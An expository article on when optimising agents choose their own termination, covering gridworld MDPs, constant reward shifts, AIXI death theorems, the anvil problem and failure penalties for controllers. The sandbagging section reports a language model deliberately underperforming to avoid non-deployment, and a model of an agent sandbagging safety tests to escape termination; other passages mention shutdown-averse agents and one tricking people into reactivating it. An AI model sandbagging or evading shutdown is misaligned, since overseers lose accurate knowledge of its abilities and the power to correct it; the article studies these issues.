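# When does an optimiser's best plan include destroying itself?

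## What does it mean for an agent to destroy itself as part of a plan?

An agent, or optimiser, is any system that chooses actions to maximise an objective, such as a chess program or a robot trained by trial and error. It self-terminates when it knowingly ends its own operation because its objective ranks that above continuing. Writers usually expect agents to protect themselves, since an agent that has stopped can do nothing more for its objective. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a formal version, in which shutdown closes off every other option. Some objectives, however, give an agent more reason to stop than to continue.

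### A grid with an exit and a pit

The textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* describes an agent on a board four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, the square directly below it is a pit worth −1, and one square near the middle is a wall. The agent loses 0.04 for each step it spends on any other square.

Each square the agent can occupy is a state. Its actions are up, down, left and right, and the number it receives at each step is its reward. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Five moves lead from the start to the exit, but an agent that makes those five moves without checking where it is reaches the exit only about 33% of the time. A solution therefore has to specify an action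 for every square the agent might reach. Such a rule is called a policy, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

The exit and the pit are terminal states. Once the agent enters either one, it cannot leave or act again. An agent that reaches the exit after ten steps collects 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

If a run can go on forever, the sum of its rewards may be infinite, and two infinite sums are hard to compare. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, explains that γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance at each step that the run ends there.

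The value U of a state s is then its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, if the agent acts as well as it can:

U(s) = R(s) + γ · max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

This is the Bellman equation, where R(s) is the reward in state s and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Gao works out one choice with γ = 1, for the third square of the agent's starting row. Heading straight for the exit, past the pit, is worth 0.632. Going back and taking the long way round is worth 0.651, so the optimal policy is to turn back.

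That choice depends on the step reward. If the designer changes it and leaves everything else alone, the optimal policy changes character several times, as *Making Complex Decisions* and Gao both show:

| Reward per step | What the optimal policy does |
|---|---|
| above 0 | keeps away from the exit and the pit alike, for ever |
| between −0.0221 and 0 | takes the long way and walks into walls rather than risk a slip into the pit |
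| −0.04 | takes the long way, with a small remaining risk |
| between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | takes the shortest route to the exit, past the pit |
| below −1.6284 | makes for the nearest ending, even if that is the pit |

In the last row the agent walks into the pit on purpose.

### The comparison that decides

An agent destroys itself when its termination value is greater than its continuation value. The termination value is the value of the agent's own end under its objective. The continuation value is the expected total future reward under the best plan that keeps the agent running for now, even if that plan destroys it later.

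Suppose moves never slip and the agent starts in the bottom right corner, directly under the pit. It receives a penalty of c for each square it occupies before reaching the pit or the exit. The penalty for its current square applies whatever it does next, so it doesn't affect the choice. Stepping into the pit gives −1, while the route to the exit passes through three more squares and gives 1 − 3c. At c = 0.04 the exit route gives 0.88, so the agent walks to the exit. At c = 0.70 it gives −1.10, so the agent steps into the pit. The two options are equal at c = 2/3. From the square to the left of the pit, the route to the exit passes through only one more square and gives 1 − c, so the agent heads for the exit whenever c is below 2.

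If the exit is bricked up, the agent's only alternative to the pit is to wander forever, with a penalty of 0.04 per step. With discounting, the total penalty is 0.04/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, wandering has a value of −0.80, which is better than the pit's −1, so the agent keeps wandering. At γ = 0.97, wandering has a value of −1.33, so the agent enters the pit. On Gao's reading of the discount factor, a run that avoids the pit would still end after about 20 steps on average at γ = 0.95 and about 33 at γ = 0.97, so the agent would accumulate more penalties at the higher value. Giving more weight to the distant future therefore favours the pit here, although one might expect it to favour survival.

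The pit has a reward value because someone assigned it one. Designers often assign no value to death, so the default matters. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering an inescapable state with a reward of 0 at every step. A designer who assigns no value to death has therefore set it to 0, which may be the lowest or the highest value on the agent's reward scale.

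*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) contains a simulation in which only the cost of the terminal state varies. The agent has a store of energy and acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. When the terminal state had a cost of 0, the agent ranked being nearly dead above being fully charged over a range of settings, which made starving the better option by its own measure. When the cost was 100, the agent stopped seeking death and still explored its surroundings.

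### Episodes, halts, replacements and wrecks

"The agent's end" can mean several things, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

The mildest case is the end of a training episode. Designers split training into runs, often with a time limit, and return the agent to a starting position after each one. Nothing has happened to the agent, but a careless learning algorithm can still treat the cutoff as a death. Many algorithms estimate the value of a step as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping, and they drop the second term when the run ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) kept that term at time limits. On a small grid with two goals, an agent trained only on short runs then learned the best policy for unlimited time, which is always to go for the more rewarding goal. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based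 Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice to drop the estimated future value after a true terminal state and keep it after a timeout.

An event called "death" may also leave the agent intact. Conitzer cites experiments in which curiosity-driven agents avoid dying in games because dying sends them back to the beginning, where little is new to them. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how they would treat actual destruction.

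Halting a program is more serious, but somebody can start it again. Conitzer worries that the operators of a system that has switched itself off might turn it back on and make the switch harder to reach. He also imagines an agent in a sealed environment whose finished work is designed to trick people into reactivating it outside. If an objective counts what happens after a restart, the termination value is p times the value of running again plus (1 − p) times the value of staying off, where p is the probability of a restart. When p is high, halting is closer to a pause.

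When an agent is replaced by a changed version, a system keeps running, perhaps on the same hardware and under the same name, but with different preferences. This can be as bad for the old objective as deletion, because the new version may no longer pursue it. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) model a safety test in which an agent that fails is either terminated or retrained, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. Replacement can also further the old objective. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that if a designer rewards an agent for being replaceable, shutdown becomes the agent's optimal outcome whenever a better successor exists.

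*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes physical destruction, the sense closest to ordinary usage, as a terminal state in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer function. Treating death as a terminal state is a modelling choice, and it affects what some agents will do. Some theorists study agents that try to keep as many future states and actions open as possible, and these agents avoid death because a terminal state offers only one. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out that in a physically realistic model, dying is the breakdown of the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and the scattered remains can occupy far more states than the living body could. Death ought then to attract these agents, unless the theory separately assumes that there must be an agent with actions to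 take.

### Reasons for self-termination, and mistakes

An agent can choose its own end for quite different reasons, even where the behaviour looks the same from outside.

An agent may have its own destruction as a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake. Conitzer considers building such a system as a safety device. In one version, the agent's primary goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work only if it fails at that. In another, shutdown is its sole goal, and its operators promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job at something else. The useful work is a second-best objective in the first version and a means of getting shut down in the second, but shutdown is a final goal in both.

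An agent may instead pursue its own end as an instrumental goal, only as a means to an objective that doesn't refer to that end. Suppose a second robot on the grid is behind a locked door, which opens if the first robot falls into the pit, and the robots' shared objective gains 5 when the second robot gets out. The first robot's termination value is then −1 + 5 = 4, so it should jump even if steps carry no penalty.

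An agent's destruction may also be a by-product of how a designer wrote the reward. Designers commonly penalise each step to make an agent hurry. A penalty of 0.04 does that, but a penalty of 0.70 sends an agent in the corner into the pit, which nobody intended. Martin and colleagues show that if every reward is negative and death counts as 0, the best policy takes any action that brings certain death at once. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards can be enough to produce that situation.

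One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would stop the agent. If it destroys itself as a by-product of a penalty on each step, lowering the penalty will stop it. A robot that jumps to open a door will stop jumping if it gets a key. An agent whose final goal is to be off will keep looking for the switch after either change.

All of this differs from destruction by mistake, where the agent ends without having ranked its end above continuing. The simplest case is a slip. An agent on the shortcut past the pit intends to reach the exit, but one sideways move in ten goes wrong, so it accepts the risk of falling without choosing to fall. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a numerical example of such a gamble. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A perilous one gives 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending everything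 before the reward arrives. If rewards count half as much at each further step, always playing safe is worth 1 and always gambling is worth 2/3, so playing safe is the better of these two plans. If the perilous action gave more than 3, gambling would be better, and the agent would very probably end within a few steps even though it placed no value on ending.

An agent can also be wrong about the danger. Martin and colleagues study AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but is impossible to run on a real computer. Each time AIXI survives a risky step, it believes less in the dangerous version of its world and more in an otherwise identical version where nothing kills it. Only its death could correct the error, and it learns nothing after that. In the limit, it assigns no probability to dying on the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. AIXI's predicted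 probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the proof relies on interpreting the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt this interpretation because they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tracks actual death, and they find it as natural to treat it as ignorance. If they are right, the theorem describes how AIXI's ignorance shrinks and its bearing on actual death is less clear, though it remains true that no agent can learn from its own death.

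### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability to avoid the consequences of performing well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if more than 50% of its answers were correct. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, the result shows that a model can act on such a comparison once it is laid out, but gives little evidence of whether it would make one unprompted.

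Sandbagging is like self-termination in that the agent gives up something a maximiser would normally keep, performance in one case and existence in the other, because its objective ranks something else higher.

A self-terminating agent gives up all its later reward, which usually distinguishes it from an agent that sacrifices reward now to protect reward later. Dyer and colleagues model the second kind, using an agent whose test scores are also its reward. If its total in the test is too high, it is terminated or retrained. Otherwise it is released and can collect reward without supervision. In one of their set-ups, the agent's favourite action scores 78.4 points on average, its least favourite scores 2.4, and the limit is 200 points over fifty rounds. The optimal agent soon chooses mostly the 2.4-point action, which protects a long run of reward after release.

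This agent is shutdown-averse, meaning it acts to avoid being switched off. A shutdown-seeking agent acts to bring about its own shutdown, so in the same test it would play the favourite action from the start and pass the limit in about three rounds. If the test switched off weak systems instead of dangerous ones, the shutdown-seeking agent would be the one to sandbag.

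## Why can adding a constant to every reward make an agent seek its own end?

Adding the same number to every reward may completely change the plans of an agent that can stop, because a plan that keeps it running longer collects that number more often. The addition doesn't change how much better good steps are than bad ones, so an agent that never stops will behave as before.

### Long lives and short ones

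Suppose a designer adds a constant c to each reward. If the agent runs forever, every policy gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

The gain is the same for all policies, so their ranking stands. If the agent stops after T steps, its policy gains

c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

and this depends on how long the agent lives. At γ = 0.9 and c = −1, a life of one step loses 1, a life of ten steps loses 6.51 and an endless life loses 10. A negative constant works as a charge for staying alive, and a positive one as a payment for it.

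To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there is no discounting. One plan earns 0.5 at each of ten steps, and another earns 0.2 at a single step and then ends the run.

| Constant added to each reward | Ten-step plan | One-step plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.2 | ten steps |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | ten steps |
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.4 | one step |
| −1 | −5 | −0.8 | one step |

The agent switches to the shorter plan when the designer subtracts more than 8/15, or about 0.53, from every reward. Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes which plan it prefers. If the original rewards are multiplied by a hundred, the plans are worth 500 and 20, and the agent still prefers the longer one.

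Adding a positive constant can have the opposite effect, making an agent put off its own end. In many tasks, the agent receives a penalty for each step until it reaches a goal, which ends the task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that if the reward per step becomes +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

This can happen without anyone adding the constant deliberately. Some systems learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If the clips are equally long, a constant adds the same amount to both, so the choices contain no information about it. The learned function may then lead an agent to seek or avoid ending the run, whatever the people wanted. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023)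 proposes treating a finished run as continuing forever in a final state with a reward of 0 at every step. All runs then have the same length, and the zero gives the learner a fixed reference point for the other rewards. The paper also suggests that this difficulty may partly explain why researchers so often force all their tasks to have a fixed length.

A designer can use a theorem from 1999 to work out how to add a constant safely. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem, which describes a way to change rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for a term for the starting state, which no policy can affect. If runs can end, the usual safeguard is to set Φ to 0 in the terminal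 state.

A constant c fits this pattern when Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state except the terminal one. Each ordinary step then receives c, and the step into the terminal state receives c/(1 − γ). With c = −1 and γ = 0.9, the designer must subtract 1 from every ordinary step and 10 from the last one. That 10 is the discounted total of subtracting 1 at every step forever, so the constant is harmless only if the penalty continues to count after the agent reaches the terminal state.

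Designers may want the value of the end to differ between tasks. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends adjusting this value when discounting pulls the agent away from the intended objective. The designer would lower it when rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids the end, and raise it when they are negative, so that the agent finishes quickly.

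### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues found the same effect in AIXI, an agent for which nobody had specified a terminal state. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and initially gives simpler programs more weight. It adjusts the weights after each percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

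Some of those programs eventually stop producing output. No general procedure can identify them all in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. AIXI therefore has to keep them among its hypotheses, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a set of probabilities a semimeasure.

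Suppose that after some action, an environment produces a percept with reward 1 with probability 0.5 and one with reward 0.5 with probability 0.3. The remaining probability of 0.2 isn't assigned to any percept. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the agent dies at this step, because a policy takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so the agent can't choose another action if no percept arrives.

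They then build a second environment that makes the death explicit by adding a "death percept" with a reward of 0. It arrives with the missing probability of 0.2 and then repeats forever, so the probabilities now add up to 1. In the original environment, the expected reward of the step is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the second environment adds only 0.2 × 0 = 0. The same holds at every later step, so each policy has the same value in both environments (Theorem 5). Death therefore counts as a reward of 0 even when nobody has assigned it a value.

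If the designer now subtracts 1 from every reward, the two percepts carry 0 and −0.5, and the expected reward of the step falls to −0.15. It falls by 0.8 rather than 1 because the agent dies with probability 0.2, and in that case there is no reward to subtract from. For the same reason, the subtraction doesn't change the expected reward of an action that is certain to kill the agent.

The two theorems about behaviour concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment, so mistaken beliefs don't affect its choices. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0, because every possible later reward has probability 0. The theorems assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0. If no reward is negative, that action must be worth more than 0, so the agent will not choose certain immediate death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action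 that might leave the agent alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Subtracting 1 from every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the scale to −1 to 0 and changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safeguard.

### How far the theorems reach

Martin and colleagues say that an agent's behaviour can change under positive linear transformations of the reward, which include both multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Only adding a constant causes the change. Multiplying every reward in the example by 10 turns 0.65 into 6.5 and leaves the value of death at 0, so the agent still prefers the same options to death.

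The result also depends on the reward for death staying at 0. If the designer had written an explicit death state and subtracted 1 from its reward too, the expected reward of the step would have fallen by the full 1, to −0.35, and the ranking of policies would not have changed. Martin and colleagues make this point too. They call the change of behaviour surprising because such shifts don't normally affect agents whose probabilities add up to 1. But the agent that avoids its goal at +1 per step does have probabilities that add up to 1. The missing probability is a special case of a common problem, and it is hard to spot because a designer may not know that the agent has a terminal state.

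Neither theorem covers rewards of mixed sign, where the agent has to compare the value of its whole future with 0. Suppose it can die now, or go through three steps at −1 followed by +1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.9, living is worth −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58, so the agent stays alive. At γ = 0.5, living is worth −1.75 + 0.25 = −1.50, so the agent dies. The best choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.79. Giving more weight to the distant future favours survival here, unlike in the earlier example, where the agent could only wander and receive penalties or enter the pit.

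The theorems also cover only certain, immediate death, but a shift well short of making an agent seek certain death can still change how much risk it accepts. In Wyeth and Hutter's gamble between a safe reward of 1 and a perilous reward of 2, playing safe was worth 1 and gambling 2/3. If the designer subtracts 0.6 from both rewards, playing safe is worth 0.4 and gambling about 0.47. The agent now prefers to gamble and will probably die within a few steps, even though every reward it can receive is still positive and Theorem 7 still holds.

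### Ignorance instead of death

The argument so far treats the missing probability as the probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that interpretation, and worked out what happens if the missing probability represents ignorance instead. The agent then has 0.2 of probability that it hasn't assigned to any particular future. Many ordinary probability distributions are compatible with its beliefs, each assigning the 0.2 differently. The agent values each policy under whichever of these distributions is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this value with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

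If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of them, the worst future is a reward of 0 at every step, which is the death state of Theorem 5. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two methods then give the same value. The values differ in the perilous environment, where the only rewards are 1 and 2. The worst future there gives a reward of 1 per step, so always gambling is worth 2/3 from the steps the agent expects to see and another 2/3 from the steps it knows nothing about. The total of 4/3 is more than the 1 from playing safe. The pessimistic rule makes the agent take more risk because the agent doesn't consider futures in which it receives nothing.

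Under their definition, adding a constant to every reward also no longer affects the agent's choices. All the distributions in the family describe futures that go on forever, so the constant changes the value of each, including the worst, by the same amount. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and the agent predicts nothing at all after some action, the worst future gives a reward of −1 at every step. No action can then rank below that action, whereas under the death reading it would have been the agent's first choice.

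This removes the suicidal agent, but if some of the missing probability really does correspond to the machine's destruction, an agent with rewards of 1 and 2 will treat destruction as a long life on the minimum reward. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. They also mention rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, which would make the constant harmless too, but amounts to ignoring every hypothesis that stops making predictions. A designer who still interprets the missing probability as death, and wants goals more general than a sum of rewards, has to choose a utility for each history that ends, as well as for those that continue.

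One argument for the worst-case method is that, for a wide class of objectives without negative values, a program can approximate a policy's value from below, getting closer the longer it runs. Under the death reading, this can fail if rewards can be negative. This computational advantage does not determine what the missing probability represents in a real machine.

### What the agent learns about its own mortality

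An agent acts on its own estimate of how likely death is, whatever value it puts on death. AIμ is given the true probability, while AIXI has to learn it. If the environment is safe, AIXI's estimate of the danger correctly goes to 0 (Theorem 9), but problems arise if the environment is risky.

There, as Martin and colleagues show, surviving a risky step shifts the agent's belief towards an environment that is identical except that it is safe (Theorem 10). Suppose the true chance of death is 10% per step, and the agent considers only these two environments and starts out giving them equal weight. About one agent in a hundred would survive 44 steps. For an agent that does, the odds in favour of the risky environment are 0.9⁴⁴ to 1, or roughly 1 to 100. It therefore estimates its chance of dying at the next step as about 0.1%, a hundred times too low.

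This reasoning is valid. Survival is evidence of safety, and an agent that had started in the safe twin would have seen the same percepts and correctly concluded that it was safe. Theorem 10 holds for any Bayesian agent of this type whose hypotheses include both environments. Theorem 11 is stronger: the estimated chance of death goes to 0 on the path the agent actually takes. This result relies on AIXI's preference for simple programs. Theorem 11 also matters less in practice than it may seem, because no agent survives forever at a constant risk of 10% per step. The loss of caution along the way is what affects behaviour.

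The agent's confidence in its survival covers only the risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other, jumping, is always fatal. An agent that never jumps receives the same percepts whether or not the jump is fatal, so it has no reason to change its opinion of jumping. It can become sure that it will live forever if it never jumps and still believe that jumping would kill it.

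### The anvil problem

AIXI can at least give some probability to its percepts stopping. According to a separate argument, it may wreck itself anyway, because nothing in its design connects the end of its percepts with its own hardware. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his mind. AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. A real machine stores its policy in physical memory, which an anvil can crush.

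The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted that AIXI and AIXItl, a computable version with limits on program length and running time, would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. They would destroy themselves by mistake, since they expect to be around afterwards to see the result.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) imagines a defender of AIXI who first suggests punishing the agent a little whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a volcano, so that it learns to keep away. Bensinger replies that this teaches AIXI what its trainers consider deadly, and they may overlook an exotic threat. Small punishments also may not deter an agent that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. And an agent that notices its trainers' hands moving towards the punishment button can work out that unsupervised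 visits to the edge go unpunished. A rescue robot, for example, would face this difficulty because it has to work close to cliffs, where a single wrong step destroys it.

The defender then proposes adding hypotheses in which the stream of percepts halts. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that these will carry too little weight. A program that reproduces the agent's whole past and then halts when the anvil lands needs one more instruction than a program that carries on. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the halting program starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Both programs fit the past equally well, so experience without anvils never changes the ratio. A small chance of finding something useful under the anvil could then outweigh the danger.

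The AIXI that Martin and colleagues describe already includes environments that stop, so on their account Bensinger goes too far when he writes that AIXI implicitly knows that death can't happen. His point about weight is harder to dismiss. Theorem 10 strengthens it, since an agent that has survived several risky steps will give the fatal hypotheses less weight than it did at first.

Whether AIXI would underrate the danger of the anvil depends on which theory of its situation is simplest, and nobody in the dispute has calculated that. One reader asked Bensinger why a theory that leaves out the agent's body should be shorter than one that includes it. Another imagined several AIXItl machines that can inspect each other's inputs. If an anvil falls on one and the others read garbage from it, the simplest account of everything they have seen might treat all the machines alike, and an agent that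 accepted that account would avoid anvils. A third reader objected that watching a twin's destruction never interrupts the watcher's own percepts. Another suggestion was a single agent running on machines in different places, which could lose one and observe that it no longer sees or acts there. Bensinger conceded that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI eventually formed a concept of death. The argument shows that AIXI isn't guaranteed to protect its hardware, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will destroy its hardware.

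Later work has looked for ways to fix this. The Alignment Forum page mentions one that changes how AIXI behaves after actions it did not choose. If engineers first tampered with the hardware in small, reversible ways, an agent that recomputes what it should have done would find that its body had not always moved as it chose, and that this had reduced its reward. It could then infer that an anvil would permanently stop its choices from controlling its body.

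Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct repair, an agent called joint AIXI that uses a single model to predict both its own actions and its percepts. They tested it on an environment where each percept copies the agent's latest action. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI's predictions can fail to settle on this rule. Its own policy may never produce those actions, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open how it would perform in practice. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

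They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015. Ordinary AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments can contain it. Reflective AIXI and its environments can all consult a hypothetical oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. This makes the agent no harder to compute than its environments, so it can treat its own actions as something its model could have produced. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

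### When the world can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there. In this model an agent is mortal because its program can change into one that no longer pursues the agent's original objective.

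They also give their agents a "delusion box", a device that alters an agent's inputs before it receives them. An agent that maximises reward will use the box to set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum, once it is confident enough that the box exists. They estimate that a probability above 1/(2 − r) is enough, where r is the average reward the agent expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67% sure.

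From then on the agent can't get more reward from the outside world, and the main threat to its reward is a change to its program. Ring and Orseau compare it with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at every step on which its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two agents have the same best policies in a simple case where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always sets its input to 0. The argument covers agents that already know their environment, and Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to approach the same behaviour. They also discuss a knowledge-seeking agent, which protects itself too because it has to stay intelligent to go on learning. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, and it won't keep using the box.

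The survival agent can become too cautious, the opposite of AIXI's failing. In one of Ring and Orseau's environments, a certain action deletes the agent's program for one step, and then the environment restores it. Because the deletion is temporary, the agent can learn from it. Once the agent gives the danger enough weight, it never tries the action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

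If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the reward-maximising agent with the box still protects its program in this model. It receives 0 at each step while its program is intact and −1 at each step after the simpleton has replaced it, because the damaged system keeps running and the subtraction applies to its rewards too. If the environment could instead halt the system for good, and halting had a value of 0, the agent would be indifferent between using the box forever and halting. Subtracting any more from every reward would make halting its best plan.

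## How heavily must failure be penalised before a controller stops choosing it?

A controller stops choosing to crash once the penalty for crashing exceeds the largest total penalty it could incur by continuing safely. Control engineers use "controller" for both an agent that steers a physical system and the policy it follows. The penalty needed depends on the task and can be a hundred times larger than any other reward in the task.

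The problem is most acute when every step is penalised. In minimum-time control, the penalty is the time a system takes to reach its target. Suppose a drone hovering at 20 metres has to get to the ground, and each second adds a penalty of 1. A controlled descent at 2 metres per second takes ten seconds, while falling with the motors off takes about two. Falling is therefore the best plan unless the designer adds a failure penalty of more than about 8.

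The stochastic shortest path problem extends this to systems whose moves have uncertain results. Each step adds a penalty until the controller enters a terminal state, and the controller looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, who analysed the problem in 1991, call a policy proper if it is certain to reach a terminal state eventually. If at least one proper policy exists, and every improper one has an infinite expected penalty from some starting point, then the best policy is proper. This guarantees that the run will end, but it could end in a crash instead of at the goal, so the designer has to choose how much more to penalise a crash.

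### The cost of carrying on

A cost per step acts as a charge for staying alive, like the constant subtracted from every reward in the previous section. Suppose each step costs 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the controller can crash at any moment for a single cost of 5. Reaching a goal n steps away costs

0.1 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99) = 10 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Distance to the goal | Cost of going there | Best plan |
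|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 3.95 | go to the goal |
| 68 steps | 4.95 | go to the goal |
| 69 steps | just over 5 | crash |
| 100 steps | 6.34 | crash |
| no reachable goal | 10 | crash |

With a crash penalty of 7, the controller would travel up to 119 steps to a goal rather than crash. With any crash penalty above 10, it would never choose to crash, because the total penalty for wandering forever is only 10.

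If a crash is k steps away and carries a penalty p, driving there and crashing gives a total penalty of 10 − 0.99ᵏ · (10 − p). This is less than 10 whenever p is below 10, so a controller with no reachable goal will head for the crash as quickly as it can, however far away it is. If p is above 10, the controller will delay even an unavoidable crash, because discounting shrinks later penalties. At p = 5, a controller that can reach both the goal and the crash will choose the goal if it is at most 68 steps further away than the crash.

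The threshold depends on the discount factor, as with the bricked-up exit in the opening section. A penalty above 1 would be enough at γ = 0.9, but it would have to exceed 100 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, no finite penalty deters a controller that has no reachable goal from choosing failure, because the cost of carrying on has no limit.

A designer might instead reward the controller for reaching the goal. A bonus of 3.7 is enough to make reaching a goal 100 steps away better than crashing with a penalty of 5. If the goal is 300 steps away, the bonus would have to be about 92, because discounting shrinks it to a twentieth of its value. A bonus has no effect if the controller can't reach the goal.

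### States from which failure is certain

In many systems, failure becomes unavoidable well before it happens. A car ten metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this distinction. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as hitting the wall. The viability kernel contains every state from which some controller can avoid the failure set forever. The speeding car is in neither set. A controller is safe if it always keeps the system in the viability kernel when the system starts there.

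Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every optimal controller is safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. Such a controller also performs the original task as well as any safe controller can. In theory, raising the penalty further changes nothing, because a controller that never fails doesn't incur it.

The proof compares values on either side of the kernel's edge. Outside the kernel, failure is certain within some number of steps T, so the controller is bound to pay the penalty, discounted by at most γ^T. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the value of every doomed state without limit. Inside the kernel, values can't fall below what the best safe controller earns. At some point every move out of the kernel becomes worse than every move that stays inside, and a sufficient penalty is

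p* = [ R_doomed · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

R_doomed is the highest reward available once failure is certain. The middle term compares r_out, the highest reward for a move that doesn't end in the kernel, with r_in, the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the value of the worst state in the kernel under the best safe controller.

In the example with a cost of 0.1 per step, the crash is immediate, so T is 0. The worst viable state is one with no reachable goal, where V_min is −10, so the formula gives a threshold of about 10, matching the direct calculation. If leaving the kernel instead leads to a 100-step fall with no cost until impact, discounting reduces the penalty to 0.37 of its size at the moment of choice, and the threshold rises to about 27.

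Massiani and colleagues work through a similar case in continuous time. A robot drives on a shelf of length 1 at a speed of 0.2. It receives −1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it receives 0. If it drives over the near edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it hits the ground and breaks. A reward that arrives after time t counts e^(−t/τ) as much as an immediate one, so τ measures how far ahead the robot looks. Their formula for the smallest safe penalty gives these values:

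| Horizon τ | Duration of the fall | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 27 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 39 |

A robot with a very short horizon gives little weight to the impact at the end of its fall, so the penalty must be large to deter it. A long horizon also raises the required penalty a little, because the robot gives more weight to the five units of time it must spend at −1 to cross the shelf. The duration of the fall matters most, and tripling it makes the required penalty almost nine times as large.

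This suggests a simple improvement, which is to penalise the earliest state from which failure is certain. If the designer ended the run and applied the penalty at the edge of the shelf, a penalty of about 1 would have the same effect as the penalty of 39. But designers rarely know where the viability kernel ends.

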